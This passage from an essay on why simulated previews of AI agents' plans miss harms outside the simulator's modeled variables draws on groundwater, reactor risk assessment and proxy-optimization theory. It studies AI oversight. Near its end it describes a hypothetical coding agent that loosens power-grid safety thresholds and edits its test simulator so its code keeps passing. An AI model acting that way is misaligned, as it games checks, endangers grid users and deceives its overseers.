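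If the two halves are equal in size and the water rises in neither, an average fall of 4 meters still rules out a fall of more than 8 meters in either. The manager can use 8 meters as a worst case and ask for a simulator with two compartments if that would be unacceptable. Analysts of nuclear plants have a similar problem. According to Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, ground shaking and flood levels can differ across a site, but the usual analysis describes the severity of an earthquake or flood with a single measure.

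Other harms occur after the simulation ends. A longer run reveals them only if the simulator represents the relevant variables. If salty water takes three years to reach the wells, a three-year run of the well simulator will not show it, because the simulator does not represent salt. Likewise, running the office simulation for another twelve months would not show that a lawyer needs the deleted files. Longer runs can also be less accurate. In Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's tests on the cart and pole, forecasts from models trained on images departed from the true motion within 30 steps, which is less than a second of simulated time.

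### The nuclear regulators' classification

Bensi and colleagues trace the NRC's division of uncertainty into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty to work by Vesely and Rasmuson in the 1980s. The NRC's current version is in NUREG-1855, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017). A PRA, or probabilistic risk assessment, starts from events that could begin an accident, such as a loss of power. Analysts then work through the equipment failures and human errors that might follow, and calculate how often these would damage the reactor core or cause a large early release of radioactive material.

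Drouin and colleagues first set aside pure chance, such as whether a pump happens to fail on a given day, because a PRA already expresses it in probabilities. The three categories all describe gaps in the analysts' knowledge:

- **Parameter uncertainty** concerns the values of inputs, such as how often a type of pump fails or how often operators make a certain mistake. Analysts give each input a probability distribution and carry it through the calculation.
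- **Model uncertainty** arises where experts have no agreed way to model something. One example is how the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps behave when they lose cooling. Analysts usually choose one model and check how far the answer moves under others.
- **Completeness uncertainty** comes from contributors to risk that the analysis leaves out.

Omissions can be known or unknown. Analysts may knowingly leave something out because no method exists for analyzing it, because they expect its contribution to be negligible, or because they lack the resources. For instance, a plant's analysis may not cover earthquakes or accidents that happen while the reactor is shut down. Experts may also disagree about how to include an effect, as they do about aging equipment and how a plant's organization affects its safety. Drouin and colleagues accept pessimistic estimates for known omissions, but have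 to rely on other protections, such as safety margins, for omissions that nobody has recognized.

They also describe a lack of completeness as a limit on the model's scope, "not in and of itself an uncertainty", though it makes people uncertain about the total risk. This distinction is useful for previews. Anyone with access to the well simulator can confirm that it has no variable for salt, but that leaves them uncertain whether there is salt near the wells and what the pumping would do to it.

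The categories overlap slightly. Drouin and colleagues say in their introduction that leaving out a hazard or an accident sequence results in model uncertainty, but in their chapter on types of uncertainty they treat missing hazards as a matter of completeness. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a missing hazard is an omission that also makes the calculated frequency of core damage wrong, just as the missing fault makes the water-level forecast wrong.

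An important difference between the NRC's problem and the reviewer's is that every reactor analysis of this kind includes the bad outcomes, core damage and a large release. Analysts trace the routes that could lead to these outcomes, and when they miss something, it is typically a route rather than an outcome. For example, Bensi and colleagues point out that a flood analysis based on the height of the water may miss damage from floating debris, erosion around foundations or water that stays for a long time.

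Missing a route to an accident makes the calculated risk too low. *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2018) argues that this error is systematic, because risk models typically include only known causes of accidents, which can be a small fraction of all causes in a new system. As an example, the paper compares the Space Shuttle's risk from known causes with its total risk. Analysts can roughly allow for this error. If they suspect they have missed half the risk, they can double the calculated frequency and check whether the plant still passes.

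The water manager cannot do this for salt, because the preview has no salt figure to double. A stricter limit on the water level would protect the drinking water only by luck. The preview does not include the bad outcome itself, so it could not show a newly discovered route leading to it.

Reactor risk assessments and previews of AI plans both cover some harms and miss others, so they differ in degree. A change at a reactor that warmed the river and killed fish would affect neither of the two main risk measures, while a preview of a driving day does include obvious bad outcomes, such as arriving late or running out of energy. But a reactor has a fixed purpose and a well-studied worst case, so regulators can decide in advance which outcomes to calculate. An AI agent with access to someone's files, money and email can cause many kinds of harm, and the simulator's makers may not know what it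 will propose next.

### Seeing an effect and knowing that it is bad

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines negative side effects as undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones. They occur because the agent's model and goals cover only part of what its actions affect. For example, a self-driving car that minimizes travel time may drive through a puddle without slowing down and soak people on the pavement.

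A system can have a good goal and still lack information it needs to achieve it. In Boston, self-driving cars programmed not to hit obstacles stopped in front of seagulls that would not move. The cars' software did not include the fact that a car can edge forward, startle the birds and drive on. The developers later added it.

Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by seven properties:

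| Property | Possible values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | Failing to detect a construction worker's hand signals is safety-critical |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Someone can repaint a marked wall but cannot unbreak a vase |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Splashing is unavoidable if every road to the destination has puddles |
| Frequency | Common or rare | A robot often dirties the rug if the rug covers most of the floor |
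| Stochasticity | Certain or probabilistic | A robot that slips may scratch the wall only 20 percent of the time |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | A robot's sensors may or may not pick up the scratch |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | The robot can deliver the box and still ruin the rug |

Exclusivity, or whether a side effect prevents the agent from finishing its task, affects what a preview shows. When a side effect does stop the agent, the preview shows a failed plan, provided the simulator includes the effect. Often, however, a side effect does not interfere with the task. Saisubramanian and colleagues say that such effects are typically hard to identify at design time. A preview that measures only task success would rate the plan highly despite them.

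A robot can observe an effect without recognizing it as bad. It may detect the scratch it made on a wall but have no information that people dislike scratches, so it does nothing to avoid making more. In a preview, the simulator and the report have to show the scratch, and the reviewer has to judge it. A human reviewer who saw the scratch would object even if the robot's goals don't cover walls. An automated reviewer would object only if its rules or training covered scratches. If the simulator draws every wall as a plain line, neither reviewer would see the scratch.

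The puddle could be a failure of either kind. If the car's model predicts the splash but doesn't penalize it, the developers can add a penalty. If the model treats a puddle as ordinary road, they first have to add water to the model, because it predicts no splash to penalize. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that many methods for avoiding side effects rely heavily on what the agent's state includes, which is often only what matters for its assigned task.

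An agent may lack knowledge of its side effects for three reasons. Harms are hard to foresee, people and cultures differ in what they mind, and developers test agents in one setting but sell them in another. For example, the risk that a robot vacuum cleaner would catch the hair of someone lying on the floor emerged only after people in Asia began using the machines. Training an agent in a simulator doesn't remove these problems, because the simulator's designers face them too. If the same team builds both the planner's model and the preview simulator, it may well leave the same things out of both.

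### Why models built for a task leave things out

Most omissions follow from the sensible practice of choosing variables to suit a particular question. Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues (2021), in *On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence*, say that models leave out details that are irrelevant "or believed to be irrelevant". In their example of how such a belief can be wrong, a household robot charges itself from the house's solar batteries and may use up the electricity that someone needs to cook dinner. A designer who thought only about the robot's chores would have had no reason to model the household's other electricity needs.

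Researchers who build learned world models explicitly aim for this selectiveness. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, surveys designs that range from reproducing every pixel to keeping only what affects decisions. He concludes that a model's state is better when it keeps what its role requires and discards what interferes with that role. Capacity is limited, so a model that uses it to represent the wallpaper's pattern has less left for predicting where the robot's arm will go.

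Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give this idea a mathematical form. Many planning programs use a model only to calculate how good it is to follow a given policy, which is a rule for choosing actions:

value now = average of [reward + γ × v(next state)]

Here v is a function that scores each state, and γ (gamma) is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and scoring functions if this calculation gives the same result with both models for every policy and scoring function in the set. If neither the reward nor any of the scoring functions depends on salt, and salt doesn't influence anything they do depend on, a model without salt is exactly as good for planning as a perfect model of the world.

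Grimm and colleagues also calculated how much of a model such requirements leave undetermined. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, a full description of how each action changes the state contains 360 independent numbers. Requiring the model to give correct answers for four policies and five scoring functions, all suitably different from one another, can leave as many as 200 of those numbers undetermined. With ten such scoring functions, only the true model meets the requirements. Grimm and colleagues consider the freedom an advantage because it allows simpler models that need less memory and computation. But a reviewer who cares about salt is using a new scoring function, and a model that is value equivalent for the old ones may be wrong for the new one.

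Current methods go further and remove what the task doesn't need. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (Feng, Zheng et al., 2026) trains a mask that determines which parts of a model's state the agent may use. Training favors masks that keep enough information to predict the task's reward and penalizes masks that keep more than that. The approach works well for control, and the resulting agents adapted efficiently to new robot tasks. But it would be a poor way to choose what to include in a preview, because training on the reward does nothing to preserve side effects that the reward ignores.

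*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) sorts information into four types, according to whether the agent can control it and whether it relates to the reward, and counts only information with both properties as useful. At the wells, the water level has both. Rainfall affects the reward, but the town can't control it, and the color of passing cars has neither property. Pumping can change the salt, but a reward based on the water level ignores it. The method therefore treats salt as noise, along with any other side effect that the reward ignores.

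A model can instead keep whatever the agent's actions influence, whether or not it matters for a task. *CF-JEPA* (2026) describes such a model, which learns from images without reward information. It separates the part of the state that actions influence from the part that changes by itself, and uses only the first part for control. This is closer to what a reviewer needs, since side effects are changes caused by actions. The model would still miss changes that don't appear in the images. It could also discard facts that the agent doesn't control but that determine whether a change is harmful, such as whether somebody is standing next to the puddle when the car splashes through it.

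An agent's success at its task indicates little about what its model lacks. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that TD-MPC2, a widely used type of agent, could score highly on the cart and pole from images even though its model tracked speed poorly. Supplying the true speeds cut the error in its internal estimate of speed from about 11 percent of the control's error to 2 percent but barely changed the score. When they removed the parts of the agent that had learned to estimate rewards and choose actions, and planned with its world model alone, the scores of the image-based versions fell sharply on the pendulum and the cart, which means that the removed parts had been making up for a bad model. These are simple systems, and they present them as counterexamples to the assumption that good control implies a good model. The counterexamples show that a planner's good record is not a sufficient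 reason to use its world model for the preview.

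## Why a preview cannot show effects outside its modeled state

If a simulator has no variable for salt, its report is the same whether or not the plan would put salt in the drinking water. This is true even when every number in the report is correct. The argument has six steps:

1. The report depends only on the plan and on the simulator's description of the real situation, meaning its modeled state and parameters at the start of the run.
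2. Two real situations can have the same description even though the plan would do unacceptable damage to an unrepresented variable in one of them and no damage in the other.
3. The report is therefore the same in both situations.
4. A reviewer who relies on the report alone gives the same verdict in both.
5. The right verdict is to reject the plan in one situation and approve it in the other.
6. The reviewer's verdict is therefore wrong in one of them.

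The first three steps fit in one line:

report = g(φ(s), plan)

Here φ(s) is again the simulator's description of the real situation s, and g is everything the program does, from applying its rules to choosing which figures to print. If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), g receives the same inputs and returns the same report. A simulator that draws random numbers can give different reports on different runs, but any particular report is equally likely in both situations. Step 1 is harder to apply to language models used as simulators, because they have no fixed list of variables.

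### An inland well and a coastal well

Two towns can have the same water level today, the same k of 10 and the same plan to pump an extra 40 units a day. One is far inland, with fresh water all around its wells. The other is on the coast, where the extra pumping would draw in seawater from rock a short distance away.

| | Inland town | Coastal town |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast fall in water level | 4 meters | 4 meters |
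| Real fall in water level | 4 meters | 4 meters |
| Drinking water after three years | Fresh | Too salty to drink |
| Right verdict | Approve | Reject |

The two previews contain no errors and both show "4 meters, limit 6", but one of the managers approves a plan that ruins the town's water supply.

Suppose a regional office reviews this plan for 100 towns with the same water level and the same k, 20 of which would draw in salt. The office receives 100 identical reports, so no rule that uses only the reports can do better than chance at identifying the 20 towns that would draw in salt. If the office approves every plan, those 20 towns lose their drinking water, and if it rejects every plan, the other 80 lose a harmless supply of extra water. Approving half the plans at random would, on average, spoil the water in 10 towns and block 40 harmless plans.

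For any one of these towns, the reviewer should put the chance of salt at 20 percent before seeing the preview. Bayes' rule gives the chance afterwards:

chance of salt after a clean preview = 0.2 × A ÷ (0.2 × A + 0.8 × B)

A is the probability of a clean preview if the plan would draw in salt, and B is the probability of a clean preview if it wouldn't. For the well simulator both are 1, so the probability that the plan would draw in salt, given a clean preview, is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8), which is still 20 percent. Any other equal, nonzero values of A and B would give the same result.

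A simulator that does represent salt might show the problem in nine out of ten towns that have it and never raise a false alarm. Then A is 0.1 and B is 1, and a clean preview lowers the chance of salt from 20 percent to about 2.4 percent. A reviewer might find the two simulators' clean previews equally reassuring.

The well preview is still useful for what it covers. It would catch a plan to pump 80 extra units, which would lower the water by 8 meters in either town. But a good forecast of the water level is not a reason to lower one's estimate of the other risks.

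### Earlier statements of the argument

Brian Cantwell Smith made an early version of this argument in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). He argued that a computer program relies on a model, which must leave out most of the world to make computation possible. But actions take place in the full world, including the parts the model omits. When a doctor follows a model of drug doses, the drug goes into a real patient, with all the characteristics the model ignores.

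Smith distinguished the relationship between a program and its model from the relationship between the model and the world. A mathematical proof that a program is correct concerns only the first, since it shows that the program agrees with a specification written in the model's terms. Simulations have the same limit because they are also defined in terms of a model. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, has since repeated the point about proofs, writing that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models" (quoted by the blogger egdaylight).

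Smith's main example is a real case in which two different situations had the same description. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles on their way to the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The designers had not anticipated this, so the system gave the same warning as it would for an attack. Smith doubted that even a formal proof of the system's correctness would have revealed the problem. Simulated attacks would have been no better if their designers had also left out the moon.

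*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Leonard Smith, 2019) makes a similar point about forecasting. Model-land is an imaginary world in which simulations are perfect. A "Big Surprise" happens when something the models cannot mimic turns out to matter, and the paper says that people who stay in model-land cannot even state that such a surprise is possible. Most of its examples, such as energy prices and global temperature, are quantities that the models forecast, so an observer can eventually see the forecast fail. The coastal well is a worse case because its forecast succeeds, so an observer sees no failure.

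Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Safe World Models* that a planner that finds no violations in its model may still be unsafe if the model omits the relevant event. They also give an abstract version of step 2, in which two histories can be equivalent for predicting an agent's reward yet differ in a variable the agent needs to choose a safe action. Saisubramanian and colleagues likewise say that whether an agent can observe a side effect generally depends on its state representation and sensors.

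Even people who want to base safety on world models accept this limitation. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers prove that an AI system satisfies a safety specification, a mathematical description of the effects people would accept. Because the proof would hold relative to a world model, the paper requires the model to cover all potential future effects of the system that are relevant to the specification. If the model omits a harmful effect, the system can still cause that harm even when the proof is valid.

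### Clues in the modeled variables

Real-world variables tend to be correlated, so the variables in a simulator may provide evidence about those it omits. This is the best reason to doubt that a preview leaves the chance of salt unchanged. Whether the preview changes that chance depends on when the evidence becomes available.

Some clues exist before the plan starts. Wells near the coast often have water levels close to sea level. Suppose that 60 percent of the wells that would draw in salt start with a low level, but only 15 percent of the others do. A reviewer who starts at 20 percent and then learns that the town's level is low should raise the estimate:

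0.2 × 0.6 ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.12 ÷ 0.24 = 50 percent

This is a large change, and the reviewer can use it before approving anything. But the information came from measuring a real well, and the reviewer could have had it without running the simulator. The simulator computes its forecast from the starting state, so the forecast cannot contain information about salt that the starting state lacked. (The 100 towns all had the same level, so their 20 percent already takes this clue into account.)

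A simulation can make such information easier to notice, though. If the groundwater starts 3 meters above sea level, a fall of 4 meters takes it 1 meter below. A reviewer who knows that seawater tends to flow toward lower groundwater may start to worry only on seeing that figure. Currie (2017), in *The Argument from Surprise*, argues that simulations can surprise scientists by bringing together different parts of what they already know. Here, the preview's figure helps the reviewer connect the fall in groundwater with what they know about seawater. The preview still could not distinguish between two coastal towns with the same starting level if a layer of clay kept seawater out of the groundwater in only one of them.

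Other clues appear only after the manager has approved the plan and pumping has begun. As seawater moves toward the coastal wells, it partly replaces the water the pumps take out. In a more realistic version of the example, the coastal town's water level might therefore fall by only 3 meters. The preview would still show 4 meters, because its equation doesn't include seawater. The manager could easily misread the real measurements, because a smaller fall than forecast looks like good news.

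Past use of the wells can make a clue available earlier. If the town once pumped hard enough to draw in some seawater, the engineers who analyzed those records would have estimated a higher k, and the simulator would now contain indirect evidence of the salt. A reviewer would still have to know what an unusually high k might mean. Reviewers can learn which modeled features tend to accompany hidden harm, but only from cases in the real system.

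### More runs and more simulators

The engineers could also run the well simulator 1,000 times with k anywhere from 8 to 12. The forecast fall would range from 3.3 to 5 meters, but no run would show salt, whatever the plan did, because the simulator doesn't model it. "0 out of 1,000" would therefore not be evidence of a tiny risk, although the same result from testing 1,000 real wells for salt would be.

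Varying the equations as well as the numbers helps with errors in the equations, but it has limits. Thompson and Smith point out that a model has a finite number of starting values, so a modeler can try a representative spread of them, but its possible structures are uncountably many and nobody knows how to sample them fairly. They see no clear reason to treat the spread of forecasts from a handful of models as a probability distribution. For the wells, a team could try ten different equations for the fall in water level, and all of them would omit salt.

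A second simulator helps if it represents something the first one omits. Using both is in effect using one larger simulator with both sets of variables, so two situations are guaranteed to produce the same reports only if they match in all of those variables. If either simulator represents salt, the inland and coastal towns no longer match.

Two simulators from different companies, written in different programming languages, may both forecast a 4-meter fall in the water level because both teams set out to predict how far the water would fall. Their agreement is good evidence about the water level, but if both omit salt, it is no evidence about salt. Wang and colleagues warn that components which share data and representations can fail together, and that a simulator's value as an evaluator depends partly on its independence from the system it evaluates. A second simulator protects against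 omissions only if its own omissions are different, so a reviewer should ask which variables it adds before counting it as a second opinion. Using simulations to choose among many plans can add to the risk.

### What the reviewer knows from elsewhere

The false alarm at Thule ended well because people knew things that the warning system did not represent. At an informal conference to assess the threat, they judged a massive attack very unlikely, a conclusion that the system's output alone would not have justified. They knew that international tensions were not particularly high, that the station's equipment was new, and that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

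A water manager who sees on a map that the town is coastal, or remembers that a neighboring town's wells turned salty, can likewise reject the plan even though the preview shows no problems. This is consistent with step 4 of the argument, which applies only to a reviewer who relies on the report alone.

That restriction matters more for some reviewers than for others. An automated reviewer that receives only the report is the reviewer in step 4. If its designers also give it the map, the geological survey and the complaints from the neighboring town, it has a chance of getting both towns right. People lose that chance when they have to decide too fast. Smith worried about proposed weapons systems that would decide within seconds whether to launch, leaving nobody time to reflect that Khrushchev was in New York. Similarly, someone who approves an office agent's plans every few seconds has information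 beyond the preview but never consults it.

Experts can also quantify what they think a simulator is missing. Thompson and Smith describe an example from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Climate models gave a range that was supposed to have a 90 percent chance of containing the average global temperature in 2100. The panel's experts used knowledge that was not in the models' output and judged that the chance of a temperature outside that range was about 33 percent, rather than 10 percent.

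This practice is good for previews, but it doesn't carry over perfectly. The climate experts were correcting the forecast of a quantity that the models contain, so they could express their doubts with one wider range. The water manager would need a more specific warning, such as "The simulator does not cover water quality, and about one in five wells like this one turns salty." A general warning that the 4-meter forecast might be wrong would direct the manager's attention to the water level instead of the water quality.

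### Adding the missing variable

Once somebody suspects salt, the engineers can add it to the model. They need a state variable for the salt near the wells, a rule for how it moves when the pumps run, and measurements of where the seawater is today. The two towns then have different descriptions and get different reports. This repair is often worthwhile, and it fully answers the argument in the case of salt.

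The new simulator still omits some effects, and the same argument applies to them. Pumping might also bring up arsenic from deeper rock or dry out a wetland. The engineers can add each effect when they think of it, but a preview that shows no problems gives them no reason to suspect that an effect is missing.

Even a long list of requirements leaves things out, as Smith showed with the example of ordering a refrigerator from an independent supplier. A buyer who wanted a contract precise enough to guarantee they would like whatever arrived would specify the temperature, volume and electricity use. They would probably forget to say that the refrigerator must not weigh more than a ton, or throw things across the room when someone opens the door. Between people, such omissions rarely matter because common sense fills the gaps. A simulator has no common sense, so anything its makers leave out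 does not occur in the simulation.

If the engineers suspect a variable but cannot model it well, they can still allow for it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model may describe a complicated thing, such as a person, by a set of possible behaviors, and that a plan should have to pass for all of them. For the wells, engineers who don't know where the seawater is might assume that it could be anywhere the geology permits, and reject any plan that fails in the worst of these cases. The simulator would sometimes block harmless plans, and the engineers would still have to know that seawater was a possible problem.

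Adding everything that comes to mind also causes problems. Thompson and Smith say that extra detail can make a complex model less accurate, because small additions interact in ways that are hard to calibrate. A larger simulator is also harder for a reviewer to understand, which makes its remaining omissions harder to spot.

If somebody has thought of a harm but the simulator omits it, an easy safeguard is to have the automated reviewer report that it cannot check for that harm. Hibbard (2012) considers agents that must learn their own model of the world in *Model-based Utility Functions*. The designer describes what the agent should care about, such as people's health, and the agent looks for something in its learned model that fits the description. If nothing fits, the agent fails or keeps searching. Similarly, if a reviewer has a rule that limits salt in the drinking water but the simulator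 doesn't model salt, the reviewer should return "cannot check". A carelessly written program would look for salt above the limit, find none and return "pass".

### Exact copies of software

Groundwater simulators simplify because nobody can copy an aquifer, but a company can copy its database, file system and programs exactly, let an agent carry out its plan on the copy, and compare the contents before and after. Step 2 of the argument therefore fails for effects inside the software. If two systems are identical in every bit, run on identical machines and receive the same inputs at the same times, the plan does the same thing to both. If the plan deletes the wrong customer record, the deletion will show up in the copy even if nobody listed it as a possible harm, provided that somebody examines all the changes.

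But the harm may occur outside the copy. In the office example, an exact copy of the disk would show the 300 deletions but not that a lawyer needs some of the files. Similarly, the copy can contain the text of every email but not its effect on the people who read it. A payment goes from the company's system to a bank, whose accounts are not in the copy.

Engineers usually replace each outside service in a preview with a stand-in, such as a fake payment service that accepts every charge, because a preview connected to the real services would send real emails and spend real money. The stand-in is itself a simulator with very few variables. If it leaves out the customer's balance, the preview will not show that the plan would overdraw the account.

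Keeping a rehearsal separate from the real system takes care. Smith recounts how an operator once loaded a training tape of a simulated Soviet attack onto a computer in the American warning system. By chance, that computer automatically took over when the main machine developed a problem, and people briefly mistook the simulated attack for a real one.

An exact copy is still a large improvement on a simplified simulator. It removes the omissions that simplification introduces, and the rest are easier to find because any effect the plan has outside the copy has to pass through a connection to another system or reach a person.

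### Why a trial on the real system is different

Critics can object that this argument would count against any evidence, since all evidence is partial. A doctor's examination misses some diseases and a test drive misses some faults, yet nobody concludes that these checks cannot reveal the unexpected. Dalrymple and colleagues reply along similar lines to people who doubt that anyone can build an accurate enough model of the world. They call this doubt "fully general" because every strategy for making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

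Every method relies on assumptions, but methods differ in whether their results can reveal a false one. The preview's calculation assumes that salt does not matter, so its result cannot contradict that assumption. If the coastal town instead pumped the extra 40 units a day for a few months as a trial, the seawater would move even if everyone assumed that salt did not matter, and in time somebody might taste the salt.

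Roush's *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation* (2017) gives the best defense of this distinction. In her main example, Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles, which are heavy and positively charged, at very thin gold foil. Some bounced almost straight back. At the time, nobody knew how positive charge is arranged in an atom, which helps determine how the particles scatter. Geiger and Marsden did not need to know, because the gold atoms already had the right arrangement. Anyone simulating the experiment with the same knowledge would have had to choose an arrangement, and the simulated particles would have scattered according to that choice.

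In Roush's words, when unknown factors affect a result, "at least the experimenter will witness their consequences". She accepts that a good simulation does equally well if nothing unknown affects the answer. Her comparison assumes that the people running the experiment and the simulation have the same background knowledge and enough skill. It concerns the evidence each method would give, so it covers even experiments nobody can carry out, such as one on a black hole.

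Roush's claim concerns a specific question the investigator has already asked. A reviewer also needs to learn about harms nobody has asked about, and Morgan's *Experiments versus models* (2005) is more helpful for this. She says a mathematical model can surprise the economist who built it, but its results always trace back to what the economist put in. Experiments can also "confound", meaning they can produce results that existing theory cannot explain.

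Morgan's example is a market that the economist Edward Chamberlin ran in a classroom in the 1940s. He gave students cards that made them buyers or sellers and limited the prices they could accept, then let them bargain. The students made more sales, at a lower average price, than the standard theory predicted, and Chamberlin came to doubt that markets even tend toward the predicted equilibrium. He could discover this only because the students were free to depart from the theory. Morgan warns that an experimenter who controls behavior too tightly loses the chance to make such discoveries.

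Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that a world model can include uncertainty about itself. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an ε of 1 percent and 20 steps, this lower bound is about 82 percent. The formula is sound, but ε has to include the chance that the model omits something important. We cannot get that number from the well simulator, so it has to come from experts or from experience with real wells.

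The other reply is that an AI system must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably to be very dangerous, and that if such a system is possible, so are accurate enough world models. This is persuasive for the parts of the world that a plan depends on, but less so for side effects, since a system could run the town's pumps perfectly for years without modeling salt.

Trials also miss some effects, and a careless trial misses the same ones the preview did. If the coastal town records only the water level, the trial report will list "4 meters" for both towns, and the six steps apply to that report as well. But the salt is now in the pipes, where a resident can taste it or a chemist can test for it. Smith says people learn from acting only if they can sense the result, reconsider their model, and recover from small mistakes.

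A trial must also resemble the full plan in the ways that matter. Morgan thinks experiments support strong conclusions because they use the same materials as the world. Roush disagrees, since a rubber ball is a poor guide to a rubber tire. She thinks the test case and the real case must belong to a kind whose members share the unknown features that determine the answer, so buyers can learn about a tire from a road test of another of the same model. A month of pumping uses the same well and water as three years of pumping, but it may end before the seawater arrives. An inland trial would be misleading for the coastal town however long it lasted.

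Some plans are too dangerous to try. Smith observed that nobody could test the planned American missile defense in a real attack. Many plans for office agents allow a reversible trial. The office agent could hide the 300 files for a month before deleting them, while the staff work as normal. Anyone who misses a file can then complain and get it back, including people whose reasons for needing it the simulation could not represent. If the only people using the folders that month are testers following a script, nobody will miss anything. Even with the real staff, a month is too short to reveal that a lawyer will need one set of files next spring.

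## What happens when plans are chosen by their previews

A planner can write many plans, preview each one and submit the one with the best score. The driving agents described earlier compared up to four plans at a time. If the simulator omits something that a plan could damage, choosing the plan with the best score can make that damage more likely than submitting a single plan without comparing it to others.

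Suppose the planner drafts ten ways to supply the town's extra 40 units of water. Eight use inland wells and need new pipes. The other two use old wells near the coast, which already have pipes but would draw in seawater. The preview correctly forecasts a 4-meter fall in water level for every plan and a lower cost for the coastal plans. Picking a plan at random would carry a 2 in 10 chance of salt, but picking the cheapest makes salt certain, because using the old coastal wells both lowers the cost and draws in seawater. One clean preview gives the manager no information about salt, but in this case the fact that a plan beat the others is evidence of it.

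Choosing plans by their previews can favor plans whose harms the preview misses, even if the planner hides nothing. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) makes the same point about AI training, where "optimizing an incomplete criterion can be enough". In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a coding agent that runs a power grid's software and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that start when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. This reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. Random changes to the software would be unlikely to do so much damage, because finding a change like this takes competence. The agent also edits the simulator so that its code keeps passing, which is a good reason to deny a planner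 write access to the preview simulator.

### Features that share a resource

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains this kind of damage with a mathematical model. The model represents the world as a list of features that people care about, where more of each is better. Raising any feature uses some of a limited shared resource. Each feature also has a minimum value. An AI system receives a *proxy*, a score that depends on only some of the features, and changes the world until the score is as high as possible.

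They prove that if this process settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits is at its floor. If an omitted feature were still above its floor, lowering it slightly would free some of the resource without changing the score, which doesn't depend on that feature. Using the freed resource on a feature that the score includes would then raise the score. The final state would therefore not have had the highest score, which is a contradiction. The proof doesn't depend on how the system searches.

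Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. The four features are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Overall value is their sum, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Equal shares give 5 of each and a total of 20. If the score counts only revenue and engagement, and no feature can fall below zero, the optimum has about 7.1 of each, no diversity or well-being, and a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, overall value rises at first, then levels off and falls.

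The theorem is about the goals people give to AI systems, so applying it to previews is an inference. The preview's score corresponds to the proxy, and the variables missing from the simulator correspond to the omitted features. The match is imperfect because a planner that compares a handful of plans may stop long before any omitted feature reaches its minimum. The theorem also assumes that every omitted feature competes for the shared resource. In the ten plans for the town, fresh water does compete with low cost, because the coastal wells are cheaper than the inland ones. If they weren't, choosing by cost would not favor salty water. Reviewers should therefore look hardest for omitted things that a plan could run down to save money, time or whatever else the preview shows.

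### A worked example with two goods

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example simple enough to check with a calculator. There are two goods, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. Overall value is x + y, neither good can fall below zero, and the resource limit is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each extra unit of either good costs twice as much as the previous one, so having a lot of one and little of the other is wasteful. The best affordable state has about 3.32 units of each, for a total of 6.64.

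Suppose a preview shows only x and the world starts with 3 of each good. The table shows one route a planner could take to the highest possible x.

| x (in the preview) | y (not in the preview) | Overall value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

A reviewer who sees only the first column sees steady progress. The first step is a real improvement because it uses spare resources. After that, each gain in x lowers y, and y falls by more for each unit of x gained. The last step adds 0.08 to x and lowers y by 1. Overall value ends at about 4.25, down from 6 at the start.

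If the world starts with 2 of each good instead, the planner reaches the same end state, but overall value rises from 4 to about 4.25. Choosing by an incomplete score can therefore leave people better off if they started with little.

### When the highest score is worse than doing nothing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition for severe harm, which Neth calls *Compactness*. Roughly, the condition is that, for any level of value, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than that level. If this holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually drives overall value below any given level, provided that the minimum of an omitted feature is low enough.

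Neth objects that the result relies too heavily on the proviso about floors. The example with two goods satisfies Compactness, yet a planner starting from 2 of each does no harm, because y cannot fall below zero. Compactness alone is therefore not enough to predict whether harm will occur. Neth also objects that Compactness excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. If overall value is x + y compressed onto a scale from 0 to 1, Compactness fails, but the planner still gives up all of y.

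Neth replaces Compactness with two conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** every best affordable state keeps at least one omitted feature above its floor. The state with the highest score is then never the best state.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its floor today, and every affordable state in which it is at its floor is worse than today. Optimizing the score then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

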